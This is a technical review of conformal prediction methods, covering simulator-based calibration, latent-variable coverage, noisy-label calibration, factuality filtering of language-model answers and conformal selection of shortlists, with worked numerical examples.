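P(θ ∈ *C*(*x*)) = average over the prior of P(θ ∈ *C*(*x*) | θ) = average over simulated data of P(θ ∈ *C*(*x*) | *x*).

CP4SBI tries to even out the coverage in the last expression, which is the coverage that matters to a Bayesian with a particular data set. The middle expression shows how the guarantee depends on the prior. Suppose the sets contain the true cause in 98 percent of simulated salad outbreaks, 90 percent of viral ones and 70 percent of those from the water tank. With prior probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, average coverage is 90 percent. But if 60 percent of real outbreaks come from the tank and 20 percent from each of the other causes, coverage falls to about 80 percent, even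 if the simulator reproduces every kind of outbreak perfectly.

A frequentist confidence set avoids this problem by requiring

P(θ ∈ *C*(*x*) | θ) ≥ 1 − α for every θ.

For a finite list of hypotheses, coverage under each hypothesis is called label-conditional coverage, and it is easy to get with a simulator. The investigators can simulate 1,000 outbreaks for each cause and set a separate threshold for each. They then don't have to defend the prior, though the sets will probably be larger when the tank is hard to recognise as the cause. A parameter θ such as a transmission rate has infinitely many possible values, so the threshold has to vary smoothly with θ. Some of the methods that Cabezas and colleagues review estimate this varying threshold by quantile regression.

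Frequentist sets still depend on the simulator being accurate. Delaunoy introduces statistical models with the example of a feather that takes √(2*h*/*g*) seconds to fall from a height *h*, plus a measurement error, where *g* is the strength of gravity. The formula leaves out air resistance, so a simulator based on it is wrong for real feathers. Suppose a user draws *g* from between 1 and 20 m/s², simulates falls from 2 metres with a typical timing error of 0.02 seconds and calibrates on the results. In simulation, 90 percent of the intervals contain the true value of *g*. A real feather might take 1.5 seconds to fall, which would give an interval of about 1.7 to 1.9 m/s², although the true value is 9.8. The intervals for nearly all other real feathers would miss it in a similar way.

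More simulations would not reveal the problem, because calibration on simulated pairs never compares the simulator with real falls. The measured time does not look suspicious either, since simulated falls take anywhere from 0.4 to 2 seconds. The user could discover the mistake by dropping the feather from 4 metres. The formula predicts that this fall would take 41 percent longer, but a feather drifting down at constant speed would take twice as long.

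Hermans and colleagues explicitly assume a correct simulator. Patel and colleagues leave wrong simulators to future work and suggest using conformal methods for distribution shift. This would work for a wrong prior if the user learned the right one, because weighting each pair by the ratio of the two priors corrects for label shift. A wrong simulator is harder to correct for. Density-ratio weights for covariate shift assume that the probability of each answer given the data stays the same. That assumption fails here, because a fall of 1.5 seconds implies a *g* of about 1.8 in the simulator and 9.8 in reality. Cabezas and colleagues also list sensitivity to wrong simulators among the field's open challenges, citing a 2025 paper by Wehenkel and colleagues that addresses it with data-driven calibration.

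### Calibrating a model on its own samples

Some users have only a learned likelihood model, with no settled cases and no simulator they trust. If the model can generate data as well as score them, they could use it as the simulator and follow the same four steps, but the results would look excellent even if the model were poor.

Suppose food and a virus each cause half of all outbreaks, and the only evidence is whether symptoms began quickly. Under the network's likelihoods, symptoms begin quickly in 90 percent of food outbreaks and 10 percent of viral ones, but the true figures are 60 and 40 percent. Whatever the evidence, the network gives its first choice a posterior of 0.9, but that choice is right in only 60 percent of real outbreaks. The investigators want 80 percent coverage, use one minus the posterior as the score and have thousands of calibration pairs. The simulator in the third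 row also exaggerates the difference between the causes, with symptoms beginning quickly in 85 percent of food outbreaks and 15 percent of viral ones.

| Source of the calibration pairs | First choice right in these pairs | Set | Coverage in these pairs | Coverage in real outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled real outbreaks | 60% | Both causes | 100% | 100% |
| Accurate simulator | 60% | Both causes | 100% | 100% |
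| Inaccurate simulator | 85% | First choice only | 85% | 60% |
| The network itself | 90% | First choice only | 90% | 60% |

An inaccurate simulator can still expose errors in a network, because its errors may differ from the network's. Samples from the network itself cannot reveal that its likelihood is wrong. If hypotheses are drawn from the network's prior and data from its likelihood, Bayes' rule with that prior and likelihood gives the correct posterior for those pairs, so any 90 percent credible set from this posterior has 90 percent coverage among them, even if that likelihood is wrong.

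Pairs of parameters and data sampled from a learned likelihood model can be used to check computations based on that model. For example, if a second network estimates the posterior that follows from the likelihood model, these pairs will show where the estimate is wrong. They do not test the likelihood model itself.

The CP4SBI tests include a similar comparison. One alternative, "self-calibration", sets the threshold for each data set from 1,000 draws from the network's own posterior. On a problem with two overlapping clusters, its sets had an average area of 8.1, compared with 9.9 for the tree version, and Cabezas and colleagues call the smaller sets overconfident. On another problem, the self-calibration sets were about a third too large. Both errors were found only because the true posteriors were available, as neither showed in the network's own draws.

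Conformal prediction on a model's own draws is a legitimate way to summarise a posterior too complicated to describe otherwise. *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (Bariletto, Ho and Rinaldo, 2025) applies it to partitions, such as divisions of patients into groups with the same underlying illness. Forty patients can be divided in about 1.6 × 10³⁵ ways, and partitions have no natural order, so an interval cannot summarise them.

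Their method takes a large sample of partitions from the posterior and splits it in two. It scores a partition by how close it lies to those in the first half,

*s*(θ) = (1/*S*) Σ exp(−γ *D*(θ, θ_*t*)),

where *D* is a distance between partitions, γ controls how quickly closeness fades and *S* is the number of partitions in that half. High scores here mean typical partitions, so the credible set contains every partition that scores above a low quantile of the second half. The coverage guarantee holds for any posterior and any sample size if the draws are independent. Draws from Markov chain Monte Carlo satisfy this only approximately, after the user has discarded most of them to weaken the dependence between neighbours.

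Bariletto and colleagues state that coverage here means "posterior probability content" and is not a guarantee about the process that generated the patients' data. A doctor could check whether all forty patients might belong to one group by seeing whether the set contains the partition that puts them together. If it does not, that partition is atypical of the model's posterior, but the patients may still all have the same illness if the likelihood behind the posterior is wrong.

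## Covering hidden quantities when no true values are available

Split conformal prediction computes the score of the true answer in every calibration case. This is impossible when the answer is hidden, even for cases that ended years ago. For example, a hospital knows that a ward had three infections last year, but not the ward's infection rate, which is the average number it would have if the same year could be repeated many times. Three infections could occur in a ward with a rate of 2 or in one with a rate of 6. Without the true rates, the hospital can't compute scores to rank or count how many past prediction sets contained the true rate.

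A simulator supplies true values by drawing them from a prior, so the coverage depends on that prior. *Beyond Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) presents a method, LatentCP, that doesn't need a prior. It uses real contexts and responses, such as a ward's type and its number of infections. It also needs a known forward distribution, or likelihood, which gives the probability of each response for every possible hidden value.

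### From responses to hidden values

Write θ for the hidden value. The user accepts a miscoverage level α for θ and chooses a smaller level γ for the response. The method then has three steps:

1. Run split conformal prediction on past contexts and responses to get a prediction set *C* for the new response, with miscoverage level γ.
2. For each candidate θ, use the forward distribution to compute the probability that the response falls in *C*.
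3. Keep the candidate if this probability is at least 1 − γ/α.

Suppose α = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, so the cut-off is 0.75, and *C* contains every count from 0 to 8 infections. Suppose also that infections follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. A rate of 6 stays in the set because it gives a count in this range with probability 0.85, while a rate of 8 is excluded because the probability is only 0.59. The set for the ward's rate runs from 0 to about 6.8.

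To prove coverage, let *R* be the probability of a response outside *C* under the new case's true θ. This number varies from case to case, but its average is the overall probability that the response misses *C*, which is at most γ. The method drops the true θ only if *R* is greater than γ/α. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its average, and here it gives

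P(*R* > γ/α) ≤ E[*R*] / (γ/α) ≤ γ / (γ/α) = α.

In the example, if *R* were above 0.25 in more than a fifth of cases, its average would have to be above 0.05.

The guarantee holds for any number of calibration cases. It assumes that the pairs of context and hidden value are exchangeable and that each response is an independent draw from its own forward distribution. The user doesn't need to know how common each hidden value is, so a wrong prior cannot reduce coverage. But the response set needs at least 1/γ − 1 calibration cases to exclude anything, or 19 in the example. With known rates, 4 would be enough for α = 0.2.

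### A valid set that excludes nothing

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the method with a hidden value θ spread evenly between −3 and 3. The response is normal with mean θ and variance 1, the context carries no information, α is 0.2 and γ is 0.1. If the nonconformity score is |*y*|, the threshold for the response is about 3.22. When θ is 3, at the edge of the range, the response falls between −3.22 and 3.22 with probability 0.59. This is above the cut-off of 0.5, so 3 stays in the set. Values nearer the middle have higher probabilities, so the set contains the whole range from −3 to 3. It is valid, with coverage of 100 percent, but it doesn't narrow the range the user already knew.

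Markov's inequality is partly responsible, because it allows for a worst case that does not occur here. A smaller γ helps a little. At γ = 0.01, the set runs from about −2.85 to 2.85.

The main reason is that the method uses the context of the new case but not its response. When the context is uninformative, any set that covers 80 percent of these hidden values must have a length of at least 4.8 out of 6. A user who knew the new response *y* could use the same forward distribution to build a much shorter interval, from *y* − 1.28 to *y* + 1.28, with a length of 2.56. This interval contains θ with probability 80 percent whatever θ is, and it needs no calibration cases.

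This matters for anyone who wants to rank explanations of data they already have. If the ward records of an outbreak are the response, LatentCP returns the causes that were plausible for such a hospital before anyone read the records. The investigators could treat the first week's records as context and the second week's as the response, but they would then need a forward distribution for the second week, given the first, under every cause.

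### Tests on synthetic data and wildfires

Zheng and colleagues tested three versions of LatentCP in eight synthetic settings, with a 90 percent coverage target and 50 runs each. All three versions reached the target in every setting. The alternatives often fell short. Two estimated how the hidden values are distributed in the population, and a third treated the hidden value that best explained each response as a true label.

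In one setting, the response is normally distributed around θ², so θ and −θ have the same response distribution, and 90 percent of the hidden values are positive. A method that includes only positive values can cover at most 90 percent of the hidden values, and missing any of the positive ones takes it below the target. LatentCP always includes both θ and −θ or neither. Its sets were larger than conformal sets calibrated on the true hidden values, especially where different hidden values produce similar responses.

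A smaller γ enlarges *C*, which makes it easier for a candidate to pass and so enlarges the sets, but it also raises the cut-off, which shrinks them. Zheng and colleagues therefore choose γ on separate tuning data. They can also average the evidence from several levels. In an example built to favour averaging, where the hidden value consists of the probabilities of three outcomes, the best single level kept 16 percent of the possible values and averaging two levels kept 12 percent. In three simpler examples, averaging gave no improvement.

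The real-data test used 1,689 large wildfires in California from 1984 to 2023. Zheng and colleagues divided the state into 179 grid cells and the years into four-year windows. The response was the number of fires in a cell, with a Poisson forward distribution, and the hidden value was the cell's underlying fire rate. They calibrated on 2008–2015, tested on 2016–2023 and set α to 0.1. Tuning γ to 0.0278, instead of using 0.05, reduced the average set size by 11.1 percent, from 0.551 to 0.490 fires per year per 1,000 square kilometres.

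The response sets contained the actual number of fires in 99.2 percent of 358 test observations, against a target of 97.2 percent. Zheng and colleagues report no coverage for the fire rates because the true rates are unknown, so the wildfire data test only the first step of the method. Even that step lacks a firm guarantee, because fires in neighbouring cells and successive windows are related and the test years all come after the calibration years.

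### When the likelihood is wrong

The step from responses to hidden values depends entirely on the forward distribution. Zheng and colleagues leave the case of a wrong forward distribution to future work, but we can derive a bound for it by adding a step to their proof.

Suppose the forward distribution that the method uses differs from the true one by at most ε in total variation. It then gives responses outside *C* a probability of at most *R* + ε, which is at most γ + ε on average. Markov's inequality now gives

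P(the true θ drops out) ≤ (γ + ε) / (γ/α) = α(1 + ε/γ).

With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, an error of ε = 0.05 raises the bound on misses from 20 to 30 percent. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution by an eighth of a standard deviation is enough to cause this error. If the response consists of forty independent measurements, each shifted by this much, the total variation distance is 0.31 and the bound rises to about 82 percent.

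This bound requires the error to be at most ε only on average over cases. If the error is at most ε in every case, the true θ falls outside the set only when *R* is above γ/α − ε, and the bound becomes α/(1 − αε/γ), or 22 percent for the same numbers. Both bounds get worse as γ shrinks. With γ = 0.01, which gave slightly shorter sets in the normal example, an error of 0.05 leaves no guarantee.

The responses may not reveal such an error. Suppose every ward has an infection rate of 8 a year, but the laboratory detects only half of the infections, so wards record 4 a year on average. With γ = 0.05, the response set is again 0 to 8 and contains 98 percent of new counts, as intended. But the forward distribution assumes that the laboratory detects every infection, so with α = 0.2 the method keeps only rates up to about 6.8 and misses the true rate in every ward. More data would not help, because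 a ward with a rate of 8 and half its infections recorded produces the same distribution of counts as one with a rate of 4 and complete records.

### Calibrating on labels that may be wrong

In many applications, the user can calibrate on a substitute for the true answer. Whether the sets then cover the true answer depends on a further assumption.

| Substitute | Assumption needed to cover the true answer |
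|---|---|
| Noisy labels | The errors do not lower the scores, or the user knows how they arise |
| Sets of possible labels | Each set contains the true label |
| Opinions of several experts | The spread of opinions matches the probability of each label |
| The model's own predictions | The user knows how often the model is right |

When labels are noisy, ordinary conformal prediction guarantees coverage of the label that someone would record for the new case. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) notes that this guarantee does not extend to the true label. Coverage still carries over if true labels tend to score no higher than recorded ones, because the threshold is high enough for both.

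Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, argue that prediction sets calibrated on noisy labels usually still cover the true labels at least as often as intended. They used 10,000 images, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's label for each image and measured how often the sets contained the majority's label. The two labels differed on about 5 percent of images. Coverage was about 93 percent, compared with 90 percent after calibration on the majority's labels. A random mistake usually produces a label that fits the image badly, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger.

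Errors the model has learned can have the opposite effect. Suppose a tenth of outbreaks come from the water tank and the laboratory always records these as viral. A model trained on these records gives the tank almost no probability. If its sets contain the recorded cause in 90 percent of outbreaks of each kind, they contain the true cause in only 81 percent of all outbreaks.

Einbinder and colleagues saw coverage fall in a simulation where errors turned rare labels into the most common one. They advise users to "feel safe" with noisy labels in general, but they say such errors are "not uncommon in medical applications", so a hospital should probably be more careful. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that label errors can raise or lower coverage, without assuming anything about how the errors arise.

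If a known share ε of the labels has been replaced by random ones, the user can correct for it. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) estimates the coverage of true labels at every possible threshold and picks the threshold that reaches the target. When the replacements are equally likely to be any label, the estimate is

coverage of true labels = (coverage of recorded labels − ε · coverage of random labels) / (1 − ε).

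Suppose ε is 0.1 and there are ten possible causes. At some threshold, the sets hold three causes on average and contain the recorded cause 84 percent of the time. They contain a random cause 30 percent of the time, so the coverage of true causes is (0.84 − 0.1 × 0.3)/0.9, or 90 percent. Requiring 90 percent coverage of the recorded causes would make the sets larger than necessary.

*Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) extends this correction to errors that depend on the true label. It still assumes that, for a given true label, errors are unrelated to the input. A laboratory that misses mild infections more often than severe ones would violate this assumption.

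A similar correction exists for numerical answers. In the tests in *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025), noisy calibration labels made intervals too long, and correcting for noise of known size brought them close to the right length. Overestimating the noise made the intervals slightly too short.

A file may also list several possible causes, such as "salad or virus", without identifying the true one. If the true cause is certain to be on the list, the user can calibrate on the highest score in the list. If the salad scores 0.45 and the virus 0.75, the user takes 0.75 as the file's score. The true cause cannot score higher, so the threshold is at least as high as it would be with the true causes, and coverage is at least 1 − α. The prediction sets grow as the lists get longer, and if every file lists every cause, they will exclude very little.

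### When experts disagree

Many data sets use the majority opinion of several experts as the true label. Suppose three of five dermatologists diagnose a rash as eczema and two as psoriasis. Calibration on the majority label treats the set {eczema} as correct. If the split among the doctors matches the real probabilities, that set is wrong in 40 percent of such cases.

Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured this effect on 1,949 skin cases with 419 possible conditions. They converted the dermatologists' rankings into a probability for each condition. Prediction sets calibrated to cover the top-ranked condition 73 percent of the time contained, on average, only 62 percent of this probability. Some sets left out serious conditions the dermatologists had listed, such as melanoma.

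To fix this, they draw calibration labels at random from the experts' probabilities, so the rash would count as eczema with probability 0.6 and psoriasis with probability 0.4. This raised average coverage to 73 percent, but the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

With one label drawn per case, the usual guarantee of 1 − α holds. Stutz and colleagues drew ten, which makes the threshold less dependent on chance. But the calibration set then contains every case ten times, so it is no longer exchangeable with the new case, and they could prove only 1 − 2α. At their chosen α, this guarantees 46 percent coverage, far below what they observed. Setting aside some calibration cases for a further correction brings the guarantee back close to 1 − α. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025), by Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, proposes another method, based on e-values, for handling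 several labels per case.

All these guarantees concern the label that experts would give. Stutz and colleagues accept this as the best one can hope for, because nobody observed the true conditions. If all five dermatologists mistake a melanoma for a harmless mole, their opinions show no disagreement, and the sets may well leave out the melanoma.

### Labels predicted by the model itself

Flechsig and Pilz (2025), in *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data*, replace the missing labels with the model's own first choices. If the first choice is right with probability 1 − β, coverage is at least

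1 − α − β.

The threshold comes from the scores of other first choices, so the new case's first choice passes it with probability at least 1 − α. That first choice is wrong with probability β. Subtracting both risks from 1 gives the coverage bound, 1 − α − β. Always reporting the first choice alone would give coverage of 1 − β, which is higher than the procedure guarantees.

In one example, Flechsig and Pilz trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to sort people by height and weight into four classes (women and men of normal weight or overweight). With α = 0.05 and true calibration labels, the sets included every class with a probability of at least 0.174, and coverage was 95.1 percent. With predicted labels, the cut-off rose to 0.575 and coverage fell to 86.8 percent, below the model's estimated accuracy of 88.7 percent. Two classes can't both have a probability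 above 0.5, so every set either contained only the most probable class or was empty.

One woman in the test data was just below the overweight threshold. The model gave her true class, normal weight, a probability of 0.264 and gave overweight 0.625. The prediction set calibrated on true labels included both classes, while the set calibrated on predicted labels included only overweight.

The bound also requires the model's accuracy, which has to be estimated from cases with known answers. Flechsig and Pilz estimated their model's accuracy from 1,000 people whose classes they knew. Anyone with access to such cases can calibrate on them directly, so the method is mainly useful when a model's owner shares the accuracy figure but withholds the data for privacy reasons.

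## Guarantees for claims and shortlists ranked by a black-box score

People can often check a written claim, such as the statement that a molecule blocks a virus, whereas they can never observe a ward's true infection rate. Several conformal methods use claims that people have labelled true or false to decide which new claims to keep. In all of these methods, the claims are readable and only the scores are opaque, much as in a model that ranks hypotheses.

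### Deleting doubtful claims from an answer

A language model can write so many different answers to a question that no prediction set could list them. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, therefore start from the one answer the model gave and remove claims until the rest is probably correct. Their method, conformal factuality, works like this:

1. Split each answer into separate claims and give every claim a confidence score.
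2. Label the claims in *n* calibration answers, and record the highest score that any false claim received in each answer.
3. Take the *k*-th smallest of these *n* numbers as the threshold, with *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before.
4. In a new answer, delete every claim that scores at or below the threshold and merge the rest into a text.

The new answer has a highest-scoring false claim too, unless all its claims are true. If the answers are exchangeable, the score of that claim is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. The method then deletes it along with every other false claim, so

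P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α.

Requiring 90 percent of answers to contain no false claims is stricter than requiring 90 percent of claims to be true, because a single false claim makes an answer fail. The threshold therefore depends on the highest-scoring false claim in each calibration answer. If more than a tenth of these answers contain a false claim with the highest possible score, the 90 percent guarantee can be met only by deleting every claim, which works because an answer with no claims left counts as correct.

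Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections. GPT-4 wrote the answers, split them into claims and merged the claims that remained after filtering. The score that worked best counted how often a claim reappeared in five further answers to the same question. Filtering raised the share of biographies without false claims from 25 to 30 percent to about 80 percent, and kept around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, deleting a tenth gave a similar gain. Each threshold was based on only 25 answers, so the result varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

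Filtering can leave a text that is true but doesn't answer the question, as happened with one of the mathematics answers. GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit *i*, got one of them wrong and gave the sum as 3*i* instead of *i*. The filter kept the two correct powers and deleted the wrong one and the sum. In longer arguments, it might also delete a step that later steps rely on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to keep claims that are coherent as well as factual. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates the distribution from which the model's answers come, instead of deleting claims afterwards.

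### Keeping more of the answer

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tried to make the filter delete fewer claims. In their tests with medical questions and GPT-3.5-Turbo, filtering with the score based on repeated answers kept 24 percent of the claims at a 90 percent target. Filtering with a weighted combination of four scores, with the weights trained to keep as many claims as possible, kept 39 percent.

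The filter still removed most of each answer, so they also let the target level vary. For each question, their method picks a level at which the filter should keep at least 70 percent of the claims, and reports that level to the user. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90 percent guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63 percent guarantee kept almost all of it. The reported levels mostly lay between 50 and 85 percent. They are calibrated: among questions of a given kind with levels between 70 and 80 percent, for example, the share of fully correct answers matches the average reported level. As with binning, this is possible because the guarantee groups similar levels together. A nearly complete answer with an accurate 63 percent guarantee is probably more useful than an empty one, although a 37 percent chance of an error is high for medical advice.

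Cherian and colleagues also checked whether the guarantee held for different topics. They asked for short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages and grouped the people by page views. With a single threshold, the error rate varied between groups. Their thresholds, which vary with the input, evened out the error rate by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. The scores were less informative here than for the medical questions, so they had to allow up to three false claims per biography to keep a reasonable amount of text.

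### Newer models and changed conditions

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated such tests with newer models, including Qwen3 and gpt-oss. The models were given a reference text sufficient to answer each question, but at high targets the filter still deleted so much that many outputs were empty. Empty outputs count as correct, so the share of correct outputs can overstate how often the non-empty ones are free of errors. If half of all outputs are empty and 90 percent count as correct, only 80 percent of the non-empty ones are free of errors. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the error rate among non-empty outputs and how often the remaining text is enough to answer the question.

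The guarantee also failed when the calibration answers came from a different model. When thresholds were set on Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 outputs, the answers of a small Qwen3 model could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Replacing the model that generates the hypotheses would therefore require labelling a new calibration set.

In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones written by gpt-5-nano. The share of fully correct outputs fell sharply. Adding enough such claims to the calibration set restored that share but left many more outputs empty, because the scores did not separate the false claims from the true ones and a higher threshold therefore removed both.

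Larger scoring models did not do consistently better. Small classifiers trained to judge whether one text supports another matched or beat the language models' own confidence ratings. Chen and colleagues report that the classifiers use over 100 times less computation, but their estimates for the smallest classifier and gpt-oss-20b differ by a factor of only about 29. If a text containing the evidence exists, a user may therefore be able to score a claim by comparing it with that text instead of relying on an opaque confidence rating.

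### Who decides that a claim is true

Each of these guarantees is about what the labellers call true. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in earlier studies' crowdsourced labels. They counted subjective claims as true and unverifiable ones as false.

Carefully labelling thousands of answers by hand is hard. Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had also written the medical answers, whether a reference answer supported each claim. Language models also generated many of the reference answers. Chen and colleagues used gpt-5-nano as the judge and validated its labels against human ones.

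Evidence about other recent judges is mixed. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels on 95.3 percent of answers to a standard set of factual questions. It accepted fewer than 1 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 8.5 percent of the right ones. The paper warns that this does not establish the judge's accuracy on long open-ended texts, for which there were no reference answers. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings of how faithful texts were to their input exactly matched human ratings in 65 to 71 percent of cases.

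The direction of errors in the calibration labels matters more than their number. *IntroConformal* (2026) calibrated a claim filter for a model that describages images and flipped 15 percent of the calibration labels at random. The filter's error rate fell from 5.4 percent to below 0.1 percent, but it abstained in 77 percent of cases instead of 25 percent. As with other noisy labels, the random errors had raised the threshold. A judge that shares the model's misconceptions could lower it, and *IntroConformal* does not resolve this kind of systematic error.

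### A shortlist with a bounded share of false items

A laboratory that can test only a few hypotheses needs a shortlist, and it can tolerate some false items if most are worth testing. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) bounds the false discovery rate, the expected share of false items on the list, where an empty list's share counts as zero.

Their method, conformal selection, tests each candidate against the assumption that it is false. It needs *n* calibration hypotheses that people have labelled true or false. Let a higher score mean a more promising hypothesis. In a simple form that Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, use, the p-value of a candidate is

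*p* = (1 + number of false calibration hypotheses that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

The rank argument shows what a low p-value is worth. For a false candidate, *p* ≤ *t* means that it is among the *t*(*n* + 1) highest-scoring false cases. Each of the *n* + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one, so

P(the candidate is false and *p* ≤ *t*) ≤ *t*.

This limit applies only to the two conditions together. Among false candidates alone, low p-values can be more common. In an example Jin and Candès give for their original version, over 9 percent of false candidates have a p-value of 0.05 or less.

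Suppose a laboratory has 99 labelled hypotheses and ten new candidates, and accepts a false discovery rate of 20 percent. Keeping every candidate with a p-value of at most 0.20 would be too lenient, because up to 10 × 0.20 = 2 false candidates would pass on average. If only four candidates pass in total, half the list could be false.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets a stricter cut-off that depends on how many candidates pass. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank *r* at which the p-value is at most *qr*/*m*, and keeps all candidates up to that rank. Here *q* is the highest false discovery rate the user will accept.

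| Rank | p-value | False calibration hypotheses scoring at least as high | Cut-off | At or below the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.20 | 19 | 0.08 | No |
| 5 to 10 | above 0.20 | 20 or more | 0.10 to 0.20 | No |

The shortlist contains the first three candidates. At a cut-off of 0.06, at most 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 false candidates would pass on average, which is 20 percent of three. This calculation is only a sketch of the proof, because the cut-off depends on the data and all the p-values share one calibration set. Jin and Candès prove that the bound still holds for independent, identically distributed cases and, under slightly different conditions, for exchangeable ones.

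The 20 percent bound applies to the share of false items averaged over many calibration sets and lists. A single list of three has zero, one, two or three false items, so its own share can't be exactly 20 percent. The third candidate's selection also depends on the first two, because its p-value of 0.05 would have failed if it had been the only strong candidate.

Long lists of candidates need many labelled cases, because no p-value can be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1). To select one hypothesis from 1,000 at a false discovery rate of 10 percent, the laboratory needs at least 9,999 labelled hypotheses. If ten candidates are equally strong, 999 labelled hypotheses are enough.

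### Drug candidates

Jin and Candès applied the method to 41,127 molecules from a screening programme for HIV drugs, of which about 3 percent were active. They trained a small neural network on 60 percent of the molecules, calibrated on 20 percent and selected from the remaining 20 percent (about 8,200 molecules). The table gives averages over 100 random splits.

| Accepted false discovery rate | Actual rate | Molecules on the shortlist | Active molecules found |
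|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 26.5 | 7.9% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 64.2 | 17.4% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 240 | 41.0% |

At the strictest level, about 90 percent of the shortlisted molecules were active, compared with 3 percent overall. But the list left out 92 percent of the active molecules, and the guarantee does not limit how many are missed. A better network might find more of them at the same false discovery rate.

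Here the labels record whether a molecule interacted with the disease, which a laboratory can measure. In a second application, to 215 job applicants, the labels recorded whether each applicant had received an offer, which Jin and Candès treated as a perfect measure of qualification. A shortlist calibrated on such labels can only reproduce the recruiters' earlier judgement, including any consistent mistakes.

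The molecules also met the exchangeability condition because the splits were random. Jin and Candès warn that real screening programmes may test some kinds of molecule more often than others. A laboratory with a fixed list of hypotheses could avoid this by testing a random sample of them and calibrating on the results. It would spend part of its budget on unpromising hypotheses, but it would know that the calibration cases resembled the rest of the list.

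### Why ordinary coverage fails at the top of a ranking

Shortlisting the molecules whose 90 percent prediction set contains only "active" does not keep the share of inactive molecules on the shortlist to 10 percent. When Jin and Candès tried this on the HIV data, the sets had almost exactly 90 percent coverage, but about 80 percent of the shortlisted molecules were inactive. Even with 99 percent coverage, more than 35 percent were inactive.

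Average coverage allows the misses to be concentrated in one kind of set, as with the single diagnoses. If 125 of 1,000 molecules get the set {active}, all 100 misses permitted at 90 percent coverage can fall among them, which leaves 20 percent coverage on the shortlist. Ranking makes this more likely because it selects the highest scores, some of which are high only because the model made a mistake.

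Jin and Ren's method instead guarantees coverage for the selected candidates:

P(the set contains the true answer | the candidate is on the shortlist) ≥ 1 − α.

A shortlisted candidate is no longer exchangeable with all the calibration cases, because it had to score highly to be selected. Jin and Ren's method therefore compares it only with a reference set, made up of the calibration cases that the selection rule would pick if they swapped places with the candidate. The rank argument holds within this set, so the method computes the threshold from the set's nonconformity scores.

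If the rule is to take the five highest-scoring candidates, the reference set consists of the calibration cases that score above the best rejected candidate. With 1,000 calibration cases, about 59 remain on average when there are 100 candidates, but only about six when there are 1,000. At 90 percent coverage, a prediction set can't exclude anything with fewer than nine reference cases. Stricter selection therefore makes the guarantee harder to use, and it also makes ordinary coverage less trustworthy.

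The selection rule can be complicated, and may even be conformal selection itself, but it must not depend on the order of the calibration cases. The user must also be able to rerun it on the swapped data. A scientist who reads a ranked list and picks whatever looks interesting has no such rule, so the method can't correct for that choice.

Selection-conditional coverage does not improve the shortlist. For a true-or-false hypothesis, the corrected set may well contain both answers, in which case the scientist knows that the high rank was weak evidence.

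### When nobody proposed the true hypothesis

All these methods choose among claims or hypotheses already proposed. If the hospital's vomiting outbreak came from contaminated ice and the list contains only the salad, a virus and the water tank, no subset of the list contains the true cause. Coverage therefore cannot exceed the probability that the truth is on the list.

The calibration set can account for true answers missing from the list if it includes past cases where this happened and gives each an infinite nonconformity score. With 99 files and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If five files had an unlisted cause, there are 94 finite scores, so the threshold is finite and slightly higher than it would otherwise be. If 15 files had an unlisted cause, the threshold is infinite, and the only valid set is one that also includes "something else". An investigator who discarded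 such files would get 90 percent coverage only among outbreaks with a listed cause. If those make up 85 percent of all outbreaks, overall coverage might be as low as 76.5 percent.

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds a set of answers by sampling repeatedly from a language model. A calibrated rule stops the sampling once the set is likely enough to contain at least one acceptable answer. A second calibrated rule rejects poor answers along the way to keep the set manageable. The method works with any language model that can be sampled repeatedly.

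Sampling can only find answers that the model can generate. If each sample has an independent 10 percent chance of being acceptable, 22 samples have a 90 percent chance of including an acceptable answer. If the chance per sample is 0.1 percent, the user needs 2,302 samples to reach the same probability. If the model never produces an acceptable answer to 15 percent of the questions, no stopping rule can reach 90 percent coverage. As with single claims, the guarantee also depends on someone's decisions about which answers were acceptable in the calibration cases.

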